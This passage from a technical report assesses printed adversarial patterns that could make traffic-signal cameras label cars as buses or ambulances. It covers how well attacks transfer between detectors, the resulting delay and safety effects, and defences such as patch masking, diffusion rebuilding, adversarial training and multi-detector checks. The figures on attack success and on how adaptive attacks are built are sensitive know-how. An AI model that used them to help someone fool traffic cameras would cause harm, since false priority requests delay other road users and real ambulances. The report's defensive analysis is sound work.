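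Attackers can also aim directly for consistency across frames. *AdvSerial* uses rendered sequences of a walking person and adds a term to the calculation that rewards long, unbroken runs of failed detections. A similar term could presumably reward unbroken runs of bus labels.

### A detector the attacker does not have

Camouflage patterns, like the bus pattern, usually lose some of their effect on detectors they were not made for. Suryanto and colleagues pointed five detectors at their two model Teslas, having computed the texture on YOLOv3 alone:

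| Detector | Average precision, plain car | Average precision, patterned car |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 90.8% | 8.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 80.8% | 26.3% |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 96.3% | 26.3% |
| YOLOX-L | 96.3% | 40.4% |
| YOLOv7 | 95.0% | 48.8% |

YOLOv7, the newest of the five, resisted the pattern best but still lost almost half its score. These drops are large for a pattern that nobody had adapted to the other four detectors. The pattern also covers the whole car, so a driver could not remove it as quickly as a printed sheet.

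Other patterns transfer far worse between detectors. Huang, Gao and colleagues computed one using the VGG-16 version of Faster R-CNN, which then recognised simulated walking people only 4% of the time. The ResNet-101 version, trained on the same pictures, still recognised them 78% of the time. The 2019 camouflage had hidden two real cars from one detector. When Suryanto and colleagues later put it on simulated cars, YOLOv3's average precision fell only from 86.0% to 83.5%, whereas a random texture lowered it to 66.9%.

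Computing a pattern on several detectors helps it work on others, as it did for Shapira and colleagues. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed a pattern on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, then tested it on SSD, an older detector they had left out. On a standard image collection, SSD's mean average precision across classes was 32% with their pattern, against 52% with a plain white patch, so some of the effect carried over. However, SSD was the only unfamiliar model, and the tests measured how much detection got worse, not how often the detector gave a label the attacker had chosen. For the printed version, Zhu and colleagues show example photographs of vehicles, and of people indoors, with and without the pattern, but give no success rates.

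Newer kinds of detector are also vulnerable. In Fang and colleagues' digital tests, camouflage generated using Faster R-CNN cut YOLOv8's average precision from 91% to 39% and had about the same effect on ViTDet, a transformer-based detector. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, correctly judged whether a vehicle was present 88% of the time in the original pictures and 32% of the time in the camouflaged ones. These figures probably overstate the danger at a junction, because the software repainted the whole vehicle separately for each photograph and the researchers had cropped the pictures so that the vehicle appeared larger. People would also find a car painted to match the trees behind it harder to see, so some of these failures may have little to do with a weakness specific to machines.

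The commercial systems that cities buy are harder to study because suppliers keep their models private. The closest large test, by Wang and colleagues, covered sign readers in four car models, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They first repeated published attacks, which hide stop signs and 25 mph signs, on the academic models. Their copies worked about as well as the originals or better, so poor copying does not explain the weak results on the cars. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

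Two complete successes out of 30 would produce an average of 6.7%, and Wang and colleagues do report an attack that beat one commercial function every time. In one such case, the original paper had reported a transfer rate below 20%. Academic results therefore greatly overstated how well the attacks would work on most cars and understated it for one. A city could not infer from the average that its own system was safe.

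*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently deceived a commercial sign reader in real driving, although the researchers had no access to its model. This result and that of Wang and colleagues are compatible if a few commercial systems are easy to fool and most are not.

Neither result applies directly to buses at junctions. The cars in Wang and colleagues' tests kept every detected sign in memory, which made hiding one especially hard. Such a memory might help an attacker who wants another vehicle to be classified as a bus. However, an attacker at a junction must make an unknown model output one particular wrong label, which is harder than making a sign go undetected.

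### How strong the threat looks

The case for taking the threat seriously starts with experiments, which have met most of the individual conditions. Patterns have worked on full-size cars, with high-mounted cameras, and against at least one commercial system. At a test site, printed posters have also made a detector assign a label chosen by the attacker. The pattern does not have to work reliably, because a driver who benefits one day in five still gains something and otherwise waits as usual. Drivers can also pick the junction and use the pattern only in good conditions, while the city's system has to handle every car in all weather. Methods have improved since 2019, notably in keeping the effect steady from frame to frame and in adapting the pattern to the camera's resolution.

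Each success came from a different experiment, with a different pattern and usually a different goal. The patterns on full-size cars stopped detectors from recognising the cars, but did not make them classify the cars as buses. The posters that did change a label came from researchers who had the detector and pictures of the site. A commuter would have neither, and would get very poor feedback, because drivers can see only the light, which is often green anyway, and not the detector's output. If the light were green on 40% of ordinary arrivals and 60% of arrivals with a working pattern, the driver would need roughly 100 trips with the pattern and 100 without it to be reasonably sure of the difference.

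Those trips would also be conspicuous. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a study of attacks on traffic signs, describes a trade-off in which making a patch more effective inevitably makes it easier to notice. A larger print would cover more pixels in the camera's image at a distance, but a police officer could also see it more easily.

At present, the pattern would probably not work for an ordinary driver facing an unknown commercial sensor. It is much more likely to work in a city that runs an unmodified public version of YOLO and where a single "bus" label is enough to trigger a priority request, because the attacker could test the pattern on the same model at home and would need it to work only for a moment.

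### The tests that are missing

Neither the experiment by Shapira and colleagues nor any study above shows how often a full-size car with a pattern designed to get it labelled "bus" would be misclassified as it approaches a junction camera. A proper test would mount the camera at its normal height and track the car from about 100 metres away to the stop line, by day, at night and in wet weather. It would also repeat the drive with no pattern, a blank sheet and a random print, because plain squares were so effective on the QCar's stop sign.

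The result should be a count of successful approaches rather than frames. Even if the pattern failed on 30 approaches in a row, its true success rate could be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. It would take about 300 failures in a row to bring that limit down to 1%.

Testers should run the complete system on a closed track, with the camera connected to any radar, the tracker and a signal controller, to see whether the car gets a longer green. They would need to repeat this on several commercial products, because the four car models behaved so differently. Ambulance recognition needs its own test, with a detector trained for that class. Suppliers are in the best position to do this work because they have the private models and can compute a pattern directly on them to measure the worst case.

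## What a false class can do to traffic

If a car is misclassified as a bus or an ambulance at a junction whose signals respond to that class, the main result is delay, mostly for other drivers. The signal controller treats a request based on a false class like a genuine one, so a false bus gets priority and a false ambulance gets preemption. Neither can give crossing streams of traffic a green light at the same time, because the clearance intervals and the conflict monitor work as usual.

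Pedestrians have less protection. Wisconsin's rules let a signal cut short the flashing "don't walk" interval for preemption, though not for priority. Under rules like these, a vehicle falsely classified as an ambulance could leave someone in the road when traffic starts to move, and the conflict monitor would not detect a fault. Local settings can prevent this. The Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Preemption for Emergency Vehicles* (2006) compares three American systems, two of which, in Fairfax County, Virginia, and Plano, Texas, do not grant preemption requests during a pedestrian phase.

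### The cost of a longer red

When a signal holds a green for a false bus, drivers on the cross street sit through a longer red. A standard formula gives their total delay, counting both the red and the time the queue takes to clear afterwards:

delay = *q r*² / (2(1 − *q*/*s*))

Here *q* is the rate at which vehicles arrive, *r* is the length of the red, and *s* is the rate at which a queue discharges on green. The queue grows steadily during the red until it holds *q r* vehicles, then shrinks at the rate *s* − *q* once the light turns green, so its graph over time is a triangle. Each waiting vehicle adds one vehicle-second of delay every second, so the total delay is the area of that triangle, which the formula gives.

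Suppose 600 vehicles an hour arrive on the cross street, or one every six seconds, and a queue discharges at 1,800 an hour, or one every two seconds.

| Length of red | Queue when the light turns green | Time to clear the queue | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | 8.3 vehicles | 25 seconds | 312.5 vehicle-seconds |
| 60 seconds | 10 vehicles | 30 seconds | 450 vehicle-seconds |
| 70 seconds | 11.7 vehicles | 35 seconds | 612.5 vehicle-seconds |

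Extending the red by 40%, from 50 to 70 seconds, nearly doubles the delay because the delay grows with the square of the red's length. The increase is 300 vehicle-seconds, or about 17 seconds for each of the 17 or 18 drivers who queue. A 10-second extension, the example Caltrans gives for a bus, would add 137.5 vehicle-seconds.

These figures cover only the street that loses time. Drivers travelling alongside the false bus get a longer green, so the net loss at the junction is smaller. The formula assumes that vehicles arrive evenly, that no queue is left over from the previous cycle, that the queue starts moving at its full rate as soon as the light turns green, and that the green lasts long enough to clear it. On a busy street, the last assumption is the most likely to fail.

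### When the calls repeat

In an example 90-second cycle, the cross street normally has 50 seconds of red and 40 of green, ignoring the yellow. A false request takes 20 seconds from that green, and the controller keeps the cycle at 90 seconds to stay coordinated with neighbouring signals. The queue needs 35 seconds to clear but gets only 20, so five vehicles are still waiting when the light turns red. They lengthen the next queue, which clears only at the end of the following green. Over the two cycles, the false request adds 675 vehicle-seconds of delay, compared with 300 if the first green were long enough to clear the queue.

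If this happens in every cycle, 15 vehicles arrive and only ten get through. After ten cycles, or 15 minutes, 50 vehicles are left waiting at the end of the green. If it happens in every other cycle, the normal green in between is just long enough to clear the leftover queue, so the queue doesn't keep growing. California's limit of one priority grant every other cycle would therefore make a large difference here, although real traffic arrives unevenly and some queues would still spill over.

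One commuter passes a given junction perhaps twice a day, too rarely to cause this. It would take a group whose cars arrived minutes apart, or a detector that kept making the same mistake.

### What genuine requests do to other traffic

Studies of real buses and fire engines give the best available estimate of the harm from false requests.

Bus priority has little effect on other traffic. In a trial at nine signals in Fullerton, the Orange County Transportation Authority found that buses saved about 3.5 seconds per signal on average. Measures of reliability for other traffic generally changed by no more than 2 or 3%, and the signals returned to coordination one or two cycles after each request. Only scheduled buses made requests in the trial, so it does not show what would happen if many cars were misclassified as buses.

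Preemption disrupts traffic more, but a single interruption passes quickly. On U.S. 1 in Fairfax County, preemption lasted 25 seconds on average, and the queues it caused on side streets normally cleared in the next signal cycle, according to the Federal Highway Administration. Near hospitals in Plano, where several emergency vehicles might come through in a short time, peak-hour traffic could take 10 to 20 minutes to return to normal.

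Part of this delay comes from lost coordination. Engineers often time the signals along a main road so that vehicles leaving one green reach the next junction as it turns green. Preemption breaks this pattern, and the controller may need several cycles to restore it. Nelson and Bullock (2000), in *Impact of Emergency Vehicle Preemption on Signalized Corridor Operation*, found that a single preemption had a minimal effect on overall travel time. When emergency vehicles followed one another closely, the average trip along the main road took, at worst, 20 to 30 seconds longer.

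The way a signal leaves preemption also affects traffic. *Minimizing Negative Impacts Caused by Emergency Vehicle Preemption on Arterial Signal Coordination* compares five exit strategies. The best one returned to the coordinated plan without a transition period, but delay for other traffic on the main road still tended to rise with the number of preemptions.

*Emergency Vehicle Signal Preemption* cites a report that emergency vehicles triggered as many as 400 preemptions a week at some signals in Las Vegas, or about one every 25 minutes. At that rate, a signal has little time for normal coordinated operation. In Plano, an average signal received about one request a day, and the busiest up to 15. The hypothetical ambulance detector described earlier would add about 20 false requests a day, so its ordinary errors could disrupt a junction more than a handful of dishonest drivers would.

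### What a driver could gain

A real bus saved about half a minute over the nine signals in Fullerton. A commuter whose car was classified as a bus at all nine, in both directions, might save a minute a day.

A vehicle misclassified as an ambulance could save much more time. Emergency drivers in Fairfax County reported saving 30 to 45 seconds at a single congested junction. However, their equipment can reach a signal from about 490 metres away, which gives the queue ahead time to move. Plano aims for at least 20 seconds between the request and the vehicle's arrival, or about 280 metres at 50 km/h. A camera that recognises vehicles from 100 metres would give about 7 seconds' warning. The cross street's yellow and red clearance would take up most of that time, and the misclassified vehicle would still be stuck behind any cars waiting at the light.

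*Emergency Vehicle Preemption Strategies using Machine Learning to Optimize Traffic Operations* (Roy, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of an early request in a simulation of a busy road in Georgia. Emergency vehicles averaged 31.4 mph without preemption and 34.4 mph when each signal responded at a fixed distance of about 300 metres from the junction, three times the range of the camera in the example above. They averaged 42.5 mph with a system that used the vehicle's GPS position and traffic data to trigger preemption earlier where that helped. The fixed trigger saved about 10 seconds per mile, and the GPS-based system saved about 30.

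Earlier requests delay other drivers more. Roy and colleagues found that saving an emergency vehicle the last second or two could require a much longer preemption and cause long queues on the side streets. They therefore accepted slightly slower emergency trips to reduce delay elsewhere.

### A real ambulance behind a false one

A vehicle misclassified as a bus should not delay an ambulance if the controller ranks emergency requests above bus requests. On U.S. 1 in Fairfax County, for example, bus priority yields to any emergency request. A vehicle misclassified as an ambulance is more dangerous because it gets the same priority as a real one.

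If the system classifies a car as an ambulance just before a real ambulance approaches on the cross street, the controller may give the car the green light first. The real ambulance then faces a red light until the car has passed and the signal has changed. In St. Paul, Minnesota, a confirmation light at each signal shows emergency drivers whether they will get the green. A solid light means they will, and a flashing light means another emergency vehicle has the green and they must yield. The ambulance crew would see the flashing light and look for another emergency vehicle, but find an ordinary car crossing in front of them.

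The delay might be well under a minute, judging by the 25-second average in Fairfax County. The crew can also cross on red with care, as they would at a signal without preemption. The Federal Highway Administration advises training emergency drivers not to rely on getting a green light, because even a working system may delay it, for example to let pedestrians finish crossing.

A false request can also leave a queue that delays an ambulance arriving later. The effect of one preemption on the next emergency vehicle was already a concern with genuine requests, and in 2001 the Federal Highway Administration finished assessing a simulation method for measuring this effect.

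### Buses and ambulances that register as cars

The opposite error, classifying a bus or ambulance as a car, causes no interruption. The vehicle is treated like any other car and loses any priority its class would have given it. This matters only where the camera alone triggers that priority.

A bus that a camera misses loses a few seconds at one signal, but repeated misses would make the route less punctual. The U.S. Department of Transportation reports preliminary results from Salem, where late arrivals fell and 62% of buses became easier to keep on schedule after the city introduced signal priority. A city whose cameras failed to recognise its buses would lose these benefits. Staff might blame traffic for the delays, because a missed bus leaves no priority request in the signal's records.

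If an ambulance loses signal preemption, the delay can affect a patient's survival. A 1978 study in Denver, cited by the Federal Highway Administration, found that preemption saved about 70 seconds per response on routes with three to six signals. After a cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls by 7 to 10% with every minute before defibrillation. Preemption also prevents crashes. Plano had seven emergency vehicle crashes at signals in the three years before it installed preemption, and four in the following 20 years.

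An attacker would find it hard to cause this error, because the pattern would have to be on the ambulance or cover part of it in the camera's view. Bad weather, an unfamiliar ambulance design or a truck blocking the view are more likely causes.

Adjusting a detector to miss fewer ambulances usually makes it raise more false alarms. When Roy and colleagues chose between models for timing preemption, they weighted time without a needed preemption ten times as heavily as time with an unneeded one. Even with that weighting, the roughly 100 false alarms in the earlier example would count as ten times as much harm as the one missed emergency vehicle, if every call lasted equally long.

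False classes also distort the records that engineers use for planning. Five false ambulances a day would barely change a junction's total traffic count, but they would raise a true count of ten ambulances to fifteen. A city might then spend money on preemption at the wrong junction. False buses would make a priority scheme appear to serve more buses than it does.

### What forged messages did in simulations

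No published simulation seems to have measured the delay caused when a camera reports a false bus or ambulance. In the closest experiments, researchers forge the radio messages that connected vehicles use to report their position and speed to traffic signals. These experiments show how sensitive signal control can be to false data, but they are not evidence that a printed pattern would work.

Chen, Yin and colleagues presented the best-known example, a congestion attack, in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* at the NDSS security conference in 2018. They studied I-SIG, a system sponsored by the U.S. Department of Transportation that had reduced total delay by 26.6% in tests at real junctions. The attacker controlled one vehicle, which could be parked nearby. Its messages carried valid digital signatures but gave a false position and speed.

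In simulations with the system's default settings, a single vehicle that claimed it would arrive very late increased total delay by as much as 68.1%. The developers had limited planning to two stages because the roadside computers were too slow to plan further ahead. This limit meant that the vehicle could make the system hold a green light for it while everyone else waited.

Planning five stages ahead removed most of this weakness when every vehicle was connected. With fewer connected vehicles, the system had to estimate where the others were, and Chen and colleagues could make it infer a long queue that did not exist. When half the vehicles were connected, this attack nearly tripled the average total delay. In one simulation, the queues for left turns outgrew their lanes and blocked the traffic going straight. During the jam, 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that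 normally took half a minute.

The signal hardware enforced minimum and maximum green times throughout, so a signal can jam a junction while operating within its safety limits. A false bus label can do much less than these messages, because it only changes the class of one real vehicle in its real position and cannot create the appearance of a queue or a late arrival.

An attacker does not need to know how the controller works. The attack in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal* (2020) used a model trained to imitate the decisions of the controller, I-SIG. Adding one false vehicle path at a time raised total delay by 19%, and a version that could add several at a time raised it by 23%.

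*Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception* (Li, Zhu and Feng, 2025) describes an attack on a system in which connected vehicles also report other vehicles that their sensors detect. The attack program created a fake connected vehicle that reported more fake vehicles around it, and average delay rose by 62.5%. A poster by Li and colleagues shows that the controller bases its decisions on the number and speed of vehicles on each stretch of road and on the current state of the signal. It does not use vehicle class, so mislabelling a car as a bus would not affect it.

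### One selfish driver or a coordinated group

Most of these attacks aim to cause as much delay as possible, whereas a commuter wants a shorter trip. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) examined who gains and who loses when one attacker exaggerates the queue on a single approach. They simulated a real junction in Cologne, with a controller that had learned by trial and error to reduce waiting. The attacker could add up to ten imaginary vehicles to each of two lanes.

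The attacker's approach had a green light 66% of the time, up from 46%. The average wait there was already short, so it fell only from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while on the other approaches it rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. Always reporting the longest allowed queue did at least as much damage as the more sophisticated method. A selfish driver can therefore do a lot of harm for almost no personal benefit, and needs no special skill once the false reports get through.

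*Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021) simulated a road network based on Monaco in which 30 of 493 vehicles worked together, and each of the 30 could pretend to be up to ten vehicles. The group's average waiting time fell from 15.3 to 1.2 seconds, while everyone else's rose from 25.3 to 40.9 seconds, with large differences between runs. In total, the group saved about 425 seconds and the other drivers lost about 7,200, or 17 seconds for every second the group saved.

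Qu and colleagues also found that the average saving per member shrank as the group grew. The signal cannot give a green to every member at once when they reach the same junction from different directions. Drivers with bus patterns would have the same problem, and their requests would also compete with those of real buses. A group that wanted to block a junction would avoid this problem, because all its cars could arrive from the same direction.

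## Defences inside the vision system

A city that uses cameras to decide which vehicles get signal priority can try to catch a false vehicle class in the vision software, before a priority request reaches the signal controller. Researchers have built many defences against adversarial patches, mostly for self-driving cars and surveillance cameras, and mostly against patches that hide an object.

In one respect a traffic signal is easier to protect than a self-driving car. If a pattern hides a stop sign, the car's software has to recover the sign, because an alert alone does not tell the car where to stop. A signal can withhold priority when its software flags a "bus" label as suspect, and a genuine bus refused by mistake loses a few seconds. *DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) criticises defences that only raise an alert, since they do not restore the correct detection. An alert is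 enough for bus priority, but wrongly refusing an ambulance would be much more serious.

Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, are harder to stop. Researchers usually build one by adding a term to the pattern's loss function that rewards evading the defence, then recomputing the pattern. Many defences that stop existing patterns do much worse against adaptive attacks.

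### Finding and masking the pattern

The oldest approach is to find the pattern in the image and cover it. In SAC ("Segment and Complete"), a separate network marks every pixel that seems to belong to a patch. The software then extends the marked area to a complete shape, blanks it and runs the detector on the result. If this worked on a car with a bus pattern on its bonnet, the detector would get a picture of a car with a blank rectangle on it and would probably report a car.

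Other methods look for a statistical sign of a patch. LGS smooths areas where the colours change sharply, and Jedi looks for areas that are unusually disordered. NutNet passes blocks of the image through a network trained to reproduce ordinary pictures and rejects the blocks that the network reproduces badly.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, put 11 such defences through the same tests, with 94 kinds of patch and 11 detectors. The main tests used patterns that hide people. The table gives average precision for people, in per cent, for six of the defences:

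| Defence | Average over all tests | Worst result | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – | – |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | 3.4 s |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 | 0.8 s |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | 0.5 s |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | about 30 s |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.07 s |

NutNet performed best, and it processes 14 images a second, which is fast enough for a traffic camera. LGS, published in 2019, beat several newer methods. PAD nearly matched NutNet on digital images but did worse than many of the other defences on printed patches, because it tended to misclassify people as patches and erase them.

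In the comparison, NAPGuard located patches best but NutNet protected the detector best, so accuracy in locating patches, which some developers had used to judge defences, does not reliably indicate protection. Zheng and colleagues also concluded that natural-looking patches, such as ones that resemble a dog, escape these defences because they differ as a group from the patches the defences were built to recognise. Earlier work had blamed fine detail, but they found about as much of it in the crude patches. Against one natural-looking kind, SAC left average precision unchanged at 73.5%. A bus pattern might escape in the same way if it came to resemble the thing it imitates, as the posters that worked on traffic lights did.

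The physical tests used 30 printed patches and 540 frames from a phone camera. The defences did worst within 30 degrees of a frontal view, which is roughly how a car approaching a junction appears to the camera.

The comparison also covered two certified defences, which offer a mathematical guarantee if the patches stay within a set number and size. With one patch in the image, they scored 68 to 71%, compared with 86 to 87% for NutNet. The guarantee covers attacks that hide objects, so it would not apply to a car that the detector finds but labels as a bus.

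The defences differed more under adaptive attacks. Zheng and colleagues bypassed SAC easily and could get past LGS by making the patch smoother. The loss that Shapira and colleagues used already rewards smoothness, so their bus pattern might have some of this advantage without any adaptation. Jedi was harder to beat, because making a patch less disordered also makes it weaker. PAD also stayed robust, partly because it relies on a large, complex model that is difficult to compute a pattern against. This reason is less reassuring, because a more patient attacker might find a way to do it.

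Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, reached similar conclusions with their own adaptive attacks on Faster R-CNN. Without a defence, average precision for people was 37.3% under attack. LGS lowered it to 24.1%, so using it was worse than doing nothing, while SAC raised it to 57.1% and Jedi to 64.4%. (Their text names SAC as the best of the older methods, but their table gives Jedi the higher score.)

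All these figures concern people whom the detector fails to find. Zheng and colleagues leave patterns printed on cars to future work.

### Rebuilding the image with a diffusion model

A masking defence can erase something that matters, as PAD did with people. Ma and colleagues try to avoid this by replacing suspicious areas with realistic content instead of blanking them. Their method, DISPATCH, uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that can fill in missing parts of a picture from their surroundings. It works in four steps:

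1. The software divides the image into a 32 × 32 checkerboard. The model redraws the "white" squares using the "black" ones as context, and redraws the black squares using the white ones.
2. The software joins the two sets of redrawn squares into a completely new image.
3. It compares the new image with the original, pixel by pixel, and sorts the pixels into a group that changed little and a group that changed a lot. A computed pattern usually falls into the group that changed a lot, because the model has learned to draw ordinary scenes.
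4. It replaces only that group with the redrawn version and passes the result to the detector.

DISPATCH raised mean average precision from 68.6% to 89.3% on pictures of people with patches meant to hide them from the detector, and slightly improved it on clean pictures. In videos of a person carrying a printed patch, YOLOv3 missed the person in 80 to 100% of frames without DISPATCH, depending on the light, and in 17 to 26% with it. Ma and colleagues also tested photographs of printed patches designed to make a detector report an object that was not there. DISPATCH cut the attacks' success rate from 42.4% to 24.8% when any false object counted as a success, and from 8.2% to 1.3% when the detector had to report the object the attacker had chosen.

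Making a detector report a false object is closer to making it misclassify a vehicle as a bus than hiding a person is, but in these tests the false object was the patch itself. None of the tests changed the class of a real object, and none focused on vehicles.

The adaptive attack used to test DISPATCH rewarded patterns that the diffusion model would redraw faithfully. DISPATCH still kept average precision at about 90% for one kind of patch, and the adapted patches became much weaker even against an undefended detector. It seems that a pattern ordinary enough for the model to reproduce is less able to fool the detector. This is good evidence for the defence, but it comes from only one kind of adaptive attack. An attacker could instead search for a pattern whose redrawn version still fools the detector.

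DISPATCH takes 0.32 seconds per image on a powerful server chip, but a traffic system could run it only on vehicles already labelled as buses, a few times during each approach, instead of on every frame.

Distant vehicles are a bigger problem. DISPATCH shrinks each image to 512 pixels across, so each checkerboard square is 16 pixels wide. With the earlier example camera, a car 50 metres away would also be about 16 pixels wide. Ma and colleagues found that larger squares could cover small objects completely, so that the model painted them out. The same could happen to distant cars and buses at a junction.

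DIFFender, an earlier diffusion defence, averaged only 56.2% in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues and took 12 seconds per image. Kazoom, Birman and Hadar (2024), in *Enhancing Object Detection Robustness*, report a more favourable result for diffusion on YOLOv5. Patches had lowered the detector's average confidence by 22%, and rebuilding the image raised it by 27%, past its original level, while SAC raised it by only 3%. But confidence is a poor measure for this threat, because a detector fooled by a bus pattern may be very confident in the wrong classification.

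### Training the detector on attacks

Adversarial training changes the detector itself. The developer generates attacks during training and teaches the detector to give the correct answer despite them. This adds no computation when the camera is running.

PBCAT, a method by Li and colleagues, starts with ordinary labelled pictures. Each object has a 50% chance of receiving a square patch at a random position inside its bounding box. The software divides the patch into 64 small squares and keeps the 32 where a change of colour would most increase the detector's error. It also adds imperceptible noise to the whole picture. It then repeatedly updates both the attack and the detector, so that the detector trains against attacks adapted to its current state.

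A detector trained this way scored 77.6% against the adaptive attack that had cut average precision for people to 37.3%. It scored 60.2% against patterned clothing that had reduced the ordinary detector to 0.2%. Its score on clean pictures fell only slightly, from 96.2% to 95.4%. The faint noise was essential. A detector trained on square patches alone scored 35.4%, no better than an undefended one.

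Li and colleagues trained PBCAT on 80 kinds of object, including cars, buses and trucks. Across all 80, average precision under attack was 37.8%, about six points higher than with the best earlier method. That average includes objects other than vehicles, such as bananas and stop signs, and counts every kind of failure, so it does not measure how often a car would be classified as a bus. They also left out the YOLO family, which matters here because most published attacks on traffic cameras concern YOLO.

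A defence against one kind of attack may not work against another. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, trained a detector on attacks against stop signs. Afterwards, patterns on stop signs succeeded in at most 19% of pictures, but patterns on cars still succeeded in 50 to 61%. A supplier worried about cars being misclassified as buses should therefore train its detector on cars carrying patterns meant to cause that error. This would be straightforward for a company that has its own detector and footage, but none of these studies tried it.

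### Comparing several detectors

A pattern computed for one detector often fails to fool another, so a system can run several detectors and flag a possible attack when they disagree. *X-Detect* (Hofman, Giloni and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on an attack very similar to the false bus. In that attack, a thief puts a printed patch on an expensive product in a smart shopping trolley that recognises products by camera. The detector still finds the product but labels it as a cheap one.

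X-Detect checks the label that the trolley's detector gives a product in two ways. One part cuts the product out of the picture along its outline and looks for matching details in ten stored photographs of each product. The other part blurs, sharpens, darkens and otherwise alters the picture, runs the original detector again on each version, and adds up the scores. If the combined result differs from the original label, the system raises an alert.

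The researchers recorded 1,700 videos with 17 printed patches. When the thief had a full copy of the trolley's detector, X-Detect caught 92% of the successful attacks and raised no false alarms. It caught 85% of the patches that had worked on unfamiliar detectors, with false alarms on 4% of the videos of honest shoppers. SAC caught only 40% in the easier of these tests and raised false alarms for 32% of honest shoppers. A check took about 0.4 seconds.

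The tests with adaptive attacks were less conclusive. The researchers could not produce a patch that fooled both the trolley and X-Detect at its real settings, so they loosened the settings to get working attacks. X-Detect still caught 95% of the patches designed to beat both of its parts. These results are encouraging, but the failure to build an attack at the real settings is weaker evidence than stopping a strong one would have been.

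The check is also easier in a shopping trolley, where the camera is close and two cartons of the same milk carry identical printing. Two city buses can have different shapes and advertisements, and a distant bus shows few details to match. However, a car and a bus differ far more in outline than two cartons do, so a version of the check based on outline could work better on the road than this one.

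AdROD, by Wu and colleagues, uses a less predictable set of detectors. For every frame, it generates ten random variations of one detector, each of which shuffles the pixels in small blocks differently. An attacker who knows exactly how the system works still won't know which ten detectors will examine the next frame. The software keeps high-confidence detections and some weak ones on which the ten detectors disagree most, since strong disagreement suggests that a pattern is interfering.

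In an outdoor test with a printed pattern on a stop sign, the attack always succeeded between 8 and 4 metres from the undefended camera. With AdROD, it succeeded in 2.5% of frames over the whole approach. In a test on 218 pictures of cars with hiding patterns pasted onto them, AdROD reduced the success rate from about 90% to between 25 and 29%. Adaptive attacks on stop signs raised the success rate against AdROD only from 19.5% to 25.7%.

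This protection slows the software from 67 frames a second to 5 on a small computer of the kind used in vehicles. A faster mode runs one detector until an object suddenly vanishes, and only then runs the others. But a patch that makes the system label a car as a bus might never trigger the other detectors, because the car has not vanished.

AdROD's rule for combining results has a similar weakness. If the original detector reports a bus and the variations report a car with lower confidence, the software keeps both boxes. This is sensible in a self-driving car, where missing a real object is the main danger. But a traffic signal that responds to any bus label would still turn green for the mislabelled car.

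The cross-model results of Shapira and colleagues suggest roughly how well a label-switch patch would work against a pair of detectors. Suppose a signal accepts a bus only if YOLOv3 and YOLOv5s both detect one. The pattern computed for YOLOv5s switched the labels of 9.7% of cars on YOLOv3, so it could fool both models for at most about one car in ten. The pattern computed for three models switched 77.8% on YOLOv3 and 86.3% on YOLOv5s. If those rates cover the same cars, it fooled both models for at least 64% of them. Adding a second public model therefore does little against an attacker who anticipates it, and a private model would be a better choice.

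### Checking that the picture makes sense over time

All these defences can work on a single photograph. A traffic camera records video, so the system can also check whether a vehicle's classification changes between frames, since a real vehicle stays the same type as it moves.

*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Mu, 2024) presents ADAV, a defence for self-driving cars that compares the detector's output with its output half a second earlier. If the difference is too large, ADAV identifies the pixels that contributed most to it, covers them and runs the detector again. On ordinary dashcam video, ADAV slowed the detector from 63 to 56 frames a second, and the rate fell to 20 when it flagged a possible attack. Patches that hid objects lowered mean average precision from 46% to 22%, and ADAV raised it to 36%. It flagged 95% of frames with large patches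 but only 52% of those with small ones. Mu pasted the patches into the video digitally and did not test an adaptive attack.

ADAV needs a clean frame to compare with. This works when a patch suddenly comes into view, but a car with a bus pattern carries it from the start. If ADAV misses a change of label, it also adds the frame with the false bus to its record of supposedly clean frames. Half a second later, it compares one false bus with another and detects nothing wrong.

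PercepGuard checks whether an object's movement fits its label. A network predicts the object's class from the size and motion of the boxes drawn around it over time, and the prediction is compared with the detector's label. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) reports that PercepGuard caught 96% of attacks in real-world experiments with displayed and projected patches.

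Two later studies tested PercepGuard. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) used 147 driving-video sequences in which YOLOv3 mistook cars for pedestrians. PercepGuard scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 means catching every attack with no false alarms, slightly below the 0.81 to 0.83 of the study's own defence. *FlyTrap* (2025), a study of attacks on cameras that follow a moving target, found that PercepGuard detected its basic attack at a high rate and raised few false alarms.

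These tests involve real vehicles and a changed class, so they are closer than most to the case of a car misclassified as a bus. A car moves very differently from a pedestrian, but cars and buses drive along the same lane at similar speeds, so a system would have to rely mainly on size to tell them apart.

*ADC* (2021) introduced adaptive attacks designed to evade consistency defences, which check whether a scene makes sense. *VOGUES*, a successor to PercepGuard, seems harder to evade. Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) found that adaptive attacks against it needed changes 30 times stronger than those in earlier work on tracked objects.

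### Measuring the vehicle with a fixed camera

Few of these defences take advantage of the fact that a junction camera never moves. An engineer can measure its height and angle once, and the software can then convert any point on the road surface in the image into a distance. The checks that follow are proposals that no study discussed here has tested against a label-switch patch, but geometry and the published rates show roughly how well they might work.

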